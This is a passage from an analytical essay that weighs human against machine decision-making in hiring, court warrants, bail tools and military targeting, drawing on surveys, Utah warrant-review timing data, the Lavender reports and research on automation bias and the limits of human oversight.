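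| Change to the hiring system | Rise in its chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
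| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

People thus valued a human decider about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued the right to a human review no more when systems made many mistakes than when they made few, although a review could help three times as many people at an error rate of 30 per cent as at 10. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat a change of less than five percentage points as negligible, and the change for this right was less than three.

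The advantage of having a human decide did not grow with the AI's error rate. It was 28.5 points when the AI wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20 per cent and 23.9 at 30 per cent. People also slightly preferred a human who saw every application to one who saw only those the AI had passed. Only a human who saw every application could reverse a wrongful rejection, but the preference was no stronger when the AI wrongly rejected more people.

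This is some evidence that people value procedure partly for its own sake, as Asaro does. It is also a reason not to read too much into the earlier finding that beliefs about accuracy explain much of the fairness gap, because here the researchers set the error rates. Still, the job seekers may have assumed that a human would bring the errors below the stated rate. They may also have doubted that appeals work in a very bad system, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. And every safeguard in the experiment came without drawbacks, whereas real appeals take time and may fail.

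Hiring differs from the use of force in that a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but the householder can't choose a different police force, and a successful appeal won't undo the raid. Wang and colleagues recommend testing whether the pattern holds when people can't apply elsewhere.

The sizes of the errors also differ greatly. In the warrants example, the program prevented three wrongful raids per 1,000 applications, whereas the hiring systems differed by up to 20 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. A wrongful raid is far worse than a wrongful rejection, so the smaller number does not by itself justify choosing the magistrate. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as rates of exchange.

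People can have practical reasons for wanting a human as well as an accurate machine. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one per cent wanted both, 14 per cent wanted only the human, and 3 per cent wanted only the AI. Many may have thought that two readers would miss less than one. The same argument supports requiring both the program and the magistrate to approve a raid.

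### A language model hears an appeal

Whether a machine seems fair is separate from whether it decides well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared a language model with real judges by reusing an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 American federal judges and 91 law students each decided a simulated appeal. Posner and Saran gave nearly the same materials to GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model when they began.

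The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported an army that committed war crimes, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting them. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The experiment varied two things:

- Precedent: some judges received an earlier decision saying that such proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The others received one saying that it was necessary, which favoured overturning it.
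- Sympathy: the defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Remorse after a war is not supposed to affect whether someone is guilty of crimes committed during it, so a judge who followed the law strictly would consider the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The percentages below show how often each group upheld the conviction. Some were calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

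| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did, in that the precedent moved its decisions 22 percentage points in the right direction and the defendant's character made little difference. The judges showed no reliable response to precedent, and they upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction much more often than the sympathetic defendant's.

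This result is narrower than it sounds. GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent suggested overturning, and Posner and Saran suspect that it leaned towards agreeing with the lower court. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so these decisions were not necessarily wrong. Most of the contrast with the judges comes from the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent against him. There were also only about eight judges for each version. They upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when the precedent was on his side than when it was against him, which is hard to explain except as chance in a small sample. And 100 runs of one model are not equivalent to 100 judges, because the runs differ only by chance.

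Whether GPT-4o was the better judge depends on what judges are for. Legal formalists think judges should decide by legal materials such as statutes and precedents. Legal realists think judges also respond to morality and policy, and many think they sometimes should. A formalist would prefer the model's decisions, while a realist might suspect that the judges had noticed something the rules left out. The law students, whom few people would want on an appeal court, decided much as the model did.

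Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who value judges because they can show mercy, might welcome the judges' response to the remorseful defendant. But that defendant was also a Croat, and the other defendant was a Serb. If nationality influenced the judges at all, some of what looks like mercy was partiality, and due process requires an impartial decider.

None of the judges' written reasons mentioned sympathy, so a defendant who read them to find out why he had lost would have learned about the statute and the precedents, but perhaps nothing about what had swayed the judge. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, though the judges had only an hour. GPT-4o never did this. A person's written reasons may therefore not be the real reasons for the decision.

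GPT-4o is now an old model. It could not take in the whole trial judgment at once, so it worked from summaries it had written. Posner and Saran obtained broadly similar results from many other models, but the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do. They do show that even a model of that generation could decide a complicated appeal competently, which counts against Asaro's factual claim about machines but not his moral one.

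### Tools that advise judges

Courts have much more experience with simpler software. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Most are closer to a points system than to a language model, and add up factors such as age and criminal record. The review found only one clear case of a justice system using advanced machine learning for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

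Simple accuracy is a misleading way to judge these tools. If fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a tool that always predicts that a person will not reoffend is right more than 95 per cent of the time but useless. Researchers therefore often use a score called the area under the curve, which measures how well a tool separates those who reoffend from those who do not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, and sentencing tools scored between 0.57 and 0.75 in the larger studies.

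These scores are better than chance but not impressive. It is also hard to compare the tool usefully with judges, because judges observe things that are not in its data, such as a defendant's remorse, and some of these may mislead them. Laboratory comparisons leave out much of what a real judge would know. Comparisons using court records are limited because nobody can observe whether a defendant whom the judge kept in jail would have reoffended if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the results mixed, a more cautious reading than Huq's view that machines often make fewer mistakes.

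The review also distinguishes a tool's accuracy from its effect on a court. Even a very good recommendation changes nothing if judges disregard it, and so far the tools have had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions. The review does not cover cases in which a tool decides alone. It also concerns predictions of future conduct, whereas an arrest warrant usually depends on what someone has already done.

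### What people say about weapons

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey by the technology think tank ITIF, found that 79 per cent of Americans surveyed said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans, who rarely agree so closely on political questions.

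The wording makes a difference, though. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which a campaign group commissioned, put two statements to 2,200 adults in March. Three-quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment". Only 57 per cent rejected the idea that AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, and 29 per cent accepted it. Three-quarters and 29 per cent add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least a few people must have agreed with both statements. They may have answered carelessly, or they may have thought, as the US Defense Department does, that a commander can exercise judgement without approving each target.

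Such polls don't reveal much about people's reasons either. In the ITIF survey, 75 per cent also said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Somebody who objects for that reason might change their mind if the weapons improved, whereas somebody who agrees with Heyns would not.

Opinion also depends on what other countries are doing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported Gallup figures showing that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Support rose to 53 per cent when people were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, although nothing about the weapons or the people they might kill had changed.

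Survey experiments also find that support can shift. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz described autonomous weapons differently to different groups. Some descriptions said that the weapons were more effective or would protect the respondents' own soldiers. He wrote in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that presenting the weapons in a positive light significantly increased support for developing them.

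In a later experiment, 999 Americans each read one of five versions of a story about a counterinsurgency operation with a United Nations mandate. Their attitudes to the autonomous weapon depended strongly on whether they thought it was more or less prone to error than a weapon operated by people. People who worried about human dignity also seemed more likely to oppose the weapons, but the evidence for this was limited. Heyns's concern may therefore matter less to the public than the risk of hitting the wrong person.

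*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment, points out that earlier experiments used almost entirely American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval. *How to Engage the Public* (2015) notes that emotive wording and descriptions that make a robot seem human can also distort people's answers.

### The public conscience in the laws of war

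Polls about weapons have unusual legal significance because of the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Its drafters knew they could not foresee every weapon or situation, and openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes the clause as a sort of back-up plan. Where no treaty covers a case, it protects civilians and soldiers under general principles of international law, derived from custom, the laws of humanity and the "dictates of the public conscience".

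Opponents of autonomous weapons can use the clause to argue that these weapons may already be unlawful, even though states at Geneva have not agreed on a treaty. If the public conscience forbids letting machines decide whom to kill, that might matter under the laws of war. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps them interpret other rules.

Horowitz argued from his experiment that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violated the public conscience. Opinion that changes so much with the context, he wrote in Duck of Minerva (2016), is "still malleable". Charli Carpenter, whose own survey had found widespread opposition, replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had tested only conditions that favoured the weapons, and that a fair test would also have told people about civilian deaths, robots going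 haywire or a greater likelihood of war.

Her objection to the design is good, but more balanced versions of it would probably have shown that opinion can move both ways, which would support his point that opinion is malleable. His argument is weaker if he meant that a malleable opinion cannot express conscience. Someone who opposes a weapon, learns that it would kill fewer civilians and then supports it may have consulted their conscience both times, and it would be more worrying if their answer stayed the same whatever they learned.

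The poll about rival countries is harder to defend in this way. People may sincerely believe that falling behind an enemy would be worse than having the weapons, but that judgement about national security does not suggest that they ever thought the weapons were wrong, or that they stopped thinking so.

Even a stable majority would be an uncertain basis for requiring a human decision. English and Australian judges invoke the public when deciding questions of bias, but they decline to settle those questions by counting opinions. The Martens clause mentions the public's conscience, so there is a stronger case for considering polls on autonomous weapons. But if these weapons are unlawful only because most people find them abhorrent, they could become lawful when people get used to them. Sparrow's argument about contempt for the dead has the same weakness.

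### Familiarity, and who gets asked

People might well get used to machines making decisions. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026), 39 per cent of regular AI users expected AI to have positive effects and 26 per cent negative ones. Among people who had used AI but not regularly, 14 per cent expected positive effects and 51 per cent negative ones. This is weak evidence that use changes minds, since people who like AI are more likely to use it. In another YouGov survey, 73 per cent of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. The figure was still 69 per cent among adults under 30, who might be expected to be at ease with the technology.

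The fairness gap between human and machine judges had not disappeared by 2026, even though hundreds of millions of people had become used to talking to AI over the previous several years. But few of them had yet been judged by it. Opinion might change faster, in either direction, after a few well-known cases in which a program prevented a wrongful raid or caused one.

A larger difficulty is that most of these studies ask bystanders. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an algorithmic system is fair only if it passes formal tests and also seems fair to the people subject to its decisions. Even if that definition is wrong, it is a reasonable account of whose perceptions matter most. The hiring experiment did ask job seekers about systems that might evaluate them, though only hypothetically. Polls about autonomous weapons usually ask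 Americans, who are much more likely to be on the side that launches such a weapon than on the side it attacks.

According to Good Authority, Carpenter's survey of Americans found that serving soldiers and veterans opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. It also found that soldiers' families were more likely to support the weapons than the soldiers themselves. Civilians may therefore approve of these weapons for the sake of soldiers who don't want them.

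But people who face punishment do not always want a human to impose it. In a laboratory game about contributing to a common fund, a person or an algorithm could penalise players. Those who had seriously broken the rules preferred the algorithm when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. Players thought the two equally fair, except when the human chose a lighter penalty, which they thought fairer. The stakes were limited to a game that everyone had agreed to play.

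## How people authorise force in practice

People who tell pollsters that a human should make the final decision presumably picture someone who considers the facts. Outsiders can rarely check whether an official does this, because officials usually work alone and leave only a signature. In Utah, however, police apply for search warrants through a website that records, to the second, when a judge opens and decides each application.

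*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a Harvard Law Review article, uses these records and is the largest quantitative study of warrants so far. It covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers made to 119 judges and magistrates between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding applications that police withdrew, judges approved 93 per cent at the first attempt. They approved 98 per cent in the end, since officers can revise a refused application and resubmit it.

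| Outcome of the review | Number | Median time | Fastest tenth took at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s | 57 s |
| Refused | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s | 2 min 33 s |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s | 30 s |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s | 57 s |

Not all of these warrants authorised force. Some let the police enter a home, while others only let them obtain someone's data from a phone or email company. About a fifth of the approved warrants concerned drink-driving, where the police usually want a blood sample, and judges approved half of those in under two minutes. Leaving them out raises the median approval time only to 3 minutes 11 seconds.

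### What speed proves

A short review can still be careful. Probable cause is a low standard, experienced judges read quickly, and officers have good reason to submit only applications likely to succeed. Judges can also skip some passages, such as those describing the officer's training. De Figueiredo and colleagues stress that nobody knows how long a review should take or what share of applications deserve approval. They could not read the refused applications, because state agencies do not keep them for long. They also decline to blame individual judges, who review warrants on shifts that include bail decisions, protective orders and late-night calls.

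A short review time can prove that a judge did not read a whole application. The average adult reads about 238 words a minute. Even at 650 words a minute, which is closer to scanning for key words, many of the judges could not have finished the applications they approved. One judge approved a nighttime no-knock raid in 46 seconds, although reading the nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts in the application would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. A long review time does not prove that a judge read the application, since a judge who has a file open for ten minutes may be on the telephone. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or left parts of them unread.

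They also read 231 approved applications chosen at random. Most seemed justified, but several had very weak grounds. In one case, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat, and a judge let them take DNA from two people although they never explained in the application what the DNA would show. Among 40 applications that judges had approved within a minute, one led to a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" with a broken screen protector. The warrant named no owner, so read literally it let the police seize any phone matching that description. The mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who had read the warrant once would probably have noticed it.

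The judges did refuse some applications, though, and spent more than twice as long on those as on the ones they approved. Some judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80 per cent. Several officers said that they had held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty, so the scrutiny a householder gets may depend on which judge is working. Judges with law degrees had much lower odds of approving an application than those without. This counts a little against *Shadwick*, which allowed clerks with no legal training to issue warrants, but only about 7 per cent of the Utah judges lacked a law degree.

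Utah's courts dispute the study. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary says it pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. That average conflicts with the study less than it seems to, because a few very long reviews can raise an average without changing the median. If nine judges take 3 minutes each and a tenth leaves the file open for 93, the average is 12 minutes but the median is 3. The researchers' own average was nearly 23 minutes before they removed 17 extreme cases, and about 9 minutes after. The complaint about inaccurate data could matter more, but the judiciary did not specify the errors in its statement to the station.

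Warrant reviews were also quick before electronic warrants. The study cites a 1985 book for which researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings, at a time when officers still appeared in person. The median proceeding lasted 2 minutes 12 seconds.

### Thirty flawed applications

Suppose the police submit 1,000 warrant applications, and 50 are flawed because they do not show probable cause. The magistrate refuses 20, which matches Utah's eventual refusal rate. If every refusal is right, 30 flawed applications still pass. If every refusal is wrong, all 50 pass and 20 sound applications are refused. The number of flawed warrants is therefore between 30 and 50, however long the magistrate spends on each file.

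At best, then, this magistrate catches 40 per cent of the flawed applications. But her refusal rate would be the same if she refused 20 files at random. She would then catch one flawed application on average, since one file in twenty is flawed, and the other 49 would pass.

To judge a magistrate who refuses 20 of 1,000 warrant applications, one would have to know which applications were flawed, and Utah's records do not include that. If only 10 were flawed, at least 10 of her refusals would be mistakes, and she would be too strict. One would also have to know whether she could have found the flaws. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot Breonna Taylor dead in her home in March 2020 while carrying out a search warrant. The judge had reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, investigations later showed that officers had lied under oath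 to get the warrant. A judge who took longer might have asked why the police needed to enter without knocking, but even a very careful one may not detect a plausible lie on paper.

The records don't show all of a magistrate's influence. Officers who expect her to read their applications may not send the weakest ones. If they would have sent another 150 flawed applications to someone who never checked, preventing those was her main achievement. A magistrate who signed everything unread could have the same effect as long as the police thought she was reading. But Utah's officers seem to know their judges' habits quite well, so they would probably find out before long.

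### The Lavender reports

In Utah, a police officer proposes a search and a judge checks it. Israeli intelligence officers have said that in Gaza, software suggested people to kill and an officer checked the suggestion. *Lavender*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, reported that the army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants.

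According to Abraham, the army first checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. It then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and, before authorising a bombing, spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly checking that the target was male.

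The 20-second figure is one person's recollection, which is much weaker evidence than Utah's timestamps. If it is accurate, the content of the check is as troubling as its length. Checking that a target is male will catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man. If one name in ten was wrong, nearly all the men among them would have passed. The officer could refuse a target but had almost no information that could give him a reason to do so. This is the clearest form of nominal approval, and looking at the same screen for ten minutes would not change that.

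Israel's army, the IDF, denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and that the supposed system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said that under its directives, analysts had to verify each target independently, and someone had to assess the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians for each one.

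Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compared the two accounts and found them partly consistent. The army was mostly describing its rules, while Abraham's sources were describing what they did. An army can require an independent check that its officers complete in 20 seconds, just as American law requires a finding of probable cause and a judge in Utah made one in 46 seconds. But the accounts conflict over whether the software itself picked people out as militants and whether officers treated its output as a list of targets.

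Later work has settled some of this. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which risked unlawful attacks. That finding concerns the quality of the tools' advice, not how carefully officers examined it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed to a concern with speed more than accuracy, but warned that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. If those systems record when an officer opens and approves each target, the army could already show how long each review took.

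Some of the deference may have been deliberate. One soldier, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*, had more trust in "a statistical mechanism" and said that "the machine did it coldly." A soldier who defers because he distrusts human judgement in wartime does not supply the judgement that requiring a human decision is meant to secure.

People did make one large decision when they approved the lists after checking the sample. This resembles Heller's "meaningful human certification", except that a 90 per cent figure does not show that the system does as well as soldiers. To show that, someone would also have to measure how often soldiers working without the system choose the wrong person.

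### The Dallas robot

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and then took refuge in a community college. After hours of negotiation, the police chief, David Brown, asked his team for a plan. The team attached a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and detonated it within a few feet of Johnson, killing him (KERA News, *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges*, 2018). This was the first time an American police force had used a robot to kill someone.

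The Dallas robot was under remote control, as DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reported, and people chose the target, the method and the moment, although the case is sometimes mentioned alongside autonomous weapons. With Lavender, if Abraham's sources are right, a machine largely chose the target and people delivered the bomb. The Dallas killing therefore meets the human-decision requirement, strange as the weapon was. It also largely meets the strict appearance requirement, since Brown openly defended the decision, saying that it "wasn't a ethical dilemma" for him and that he would do it again.

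Other parts of due process were less clearly met. Brown commanded the officers Johnson had been shooting, so he was hardly impartial. Police do not need an impartial decider in an emergency, and Brown said Johnson had told negotiators how many more people he wanted to kill. But the standoff lasted for hours, and whether police could safely have waited longer depends on what Johnson could still do from where he was.

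A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018, but that does not establish that the killing was necessary. The authorities withheld the transcripts of the negotiations and the ballistic reports, which would be among the best evidence on that question. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* noted that little more was known about the decision to use the robot. The public knows who authorised the force and what reasons he gave, but cannot check those reasons.

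### People who supervise machines

Lavender's reviewers reportedly had very little time or information. Experiments suggest that people defer to machines even when they have enough of both, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of people doing a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag. Some also followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew were completely reliable. People without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

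The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested something closer to official oversight in an experiment published in 2025. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. As supervisors, they were supposed to protect applicants from a biased system, but they were as likely to follow one that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

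People don't always defer to software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found that judges often disregard the scores that risk tools give them. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Wisconsin and found that giving a judge a tool's recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool would have made them less accurate. This is evidence that the judge was making real decisions, and fairly good ones, but it comes from a single setting and we can infer little from it about newer software.

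A distinction that Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker borrowed from signal detection theory makes these findings easier to combine. Their 2025 account of effective oversight treats a supervisor's ability to tell bad outputs from good ones as separate from her general readiness to reject. Suppose one magistrate refuses 20 of the 1,000 applications and catches 16 of the 50 flawed ones, while a second refuses 200 and catches 40. The second lets through far fewer bad warrants, but she also refuses 160 sound applications, where the first refuses 4. By the usual statistical measure, the first is better at telling flawed applications from sound ones. Urging the first magistrate to be tougher would change her readiness to refuse, while giving her better evidence, or more time to read it, might improve her ability to tell them apart.

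Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that policymakers have relied on people to oversee algorithms, though the evidence suggests they cannot do it. He thinks the resulting rules do harm, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that its proposed oversight works, before adopting either. A police force that wanted a magistrate to check its software would first have to test whether magistrates catch the software's mistakes.

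The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and Elish argues that the nearest human in a complicated automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel showed that a signal had been sent to close a valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the panel was misleading.

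Her argument is a problem for anyone who wants a human to decide so that somebody will be answerable. If a magistrate has three minutes, a long file and a program that is nearly always right, she can be blamed for what she signs but has little control over the result, so by Heyns's standard she is not responsible for it.

### Better conditions

A defender of the human-decision requirement can reply that none of this refutes it. If judges do not read applications, they are not meeting the requirement, and the remedy is to make them read. Similarly, the lies in the Louisville case do not show that officers should stop swearing oaths. Asaro never claimed that a signature was enough, and asks for time, training and information as well as a human.

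Better conditions for reviewing warrants would not be very expensive for a state like Utah, which has more than three million people. Its judges received about 32 applications a day during the study. Spending ten more minutes on each would take a little over five hours a day across the state, or roughly one judge's full-time work. The actual expense would be higher because applications arrive at night and in eight separate districts, and some applications would have to wait.

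De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that a compulsory timer would make judges spend longer reading, since a judge could open the file and do something else. They prefer random audits, in which a second judge reviews everything a colleague decided in a given hour, and meetings where judges go over past decisions with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. They also suggest panels of magistrates for the most dangerous warrants, such as those for no-knock raids.

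Courts could also measure how often magistrates catch flawed applications, which the Utah records don't show. Airport security systems project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags to see whether screeners notice. A court could likewise slip a few invented applications with known flaws into a magistrate's queue, and cancel any warrant she issued on them before the police could act. After a few months it would know roughly what share of such flaws she caught. It would not know how well she handled a convincing lie, but the tests might keep her reading, since she could no longer assume that the next file was sound.

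A magistrate also needs to be able to refuse without suffering for it. Utah's officers could wait for a more lenient judge, which weakens a strict judge's refusals even though nobody overrules her. Assigning applications at random would make that harder. In an army, a reviewer who rejects targets may have to answer to a commander who wants more of them, so formal permission to refuse may not be enough.

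The reply is weaker if good conditions don't help magistrates catch errors. Someone who checks a program that is right 998 times in a thousand will find almost nothing wrong for weeks, and it may be unreasonable to expect her to stay alert. If testing showed that even rested, well-informed magistrates missed most of the program's errors, there would no longer be a good argument for having them there to catch mistakes. Asaro's argument would still stand because he values the human decision for itself, but he would need magistrates to decide each case before seeing the program's answer. That would take longer than checking its work, and might be the only way to keep the decision theirs.

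Good conditions are also harder to provide in war, though perhaps not as hard as armies suggest. A hundred analysts working sixty-hour weeks could spend an hour on each of 30,000 names in five weeks. Some targets would move in the meantime, and the army would make fewer strikes in the first weeks of a war. Huq might see the delay as a reason to keep people in the process, but a commander who adopted the software to strike faster would see it as defeating the software's purpose.
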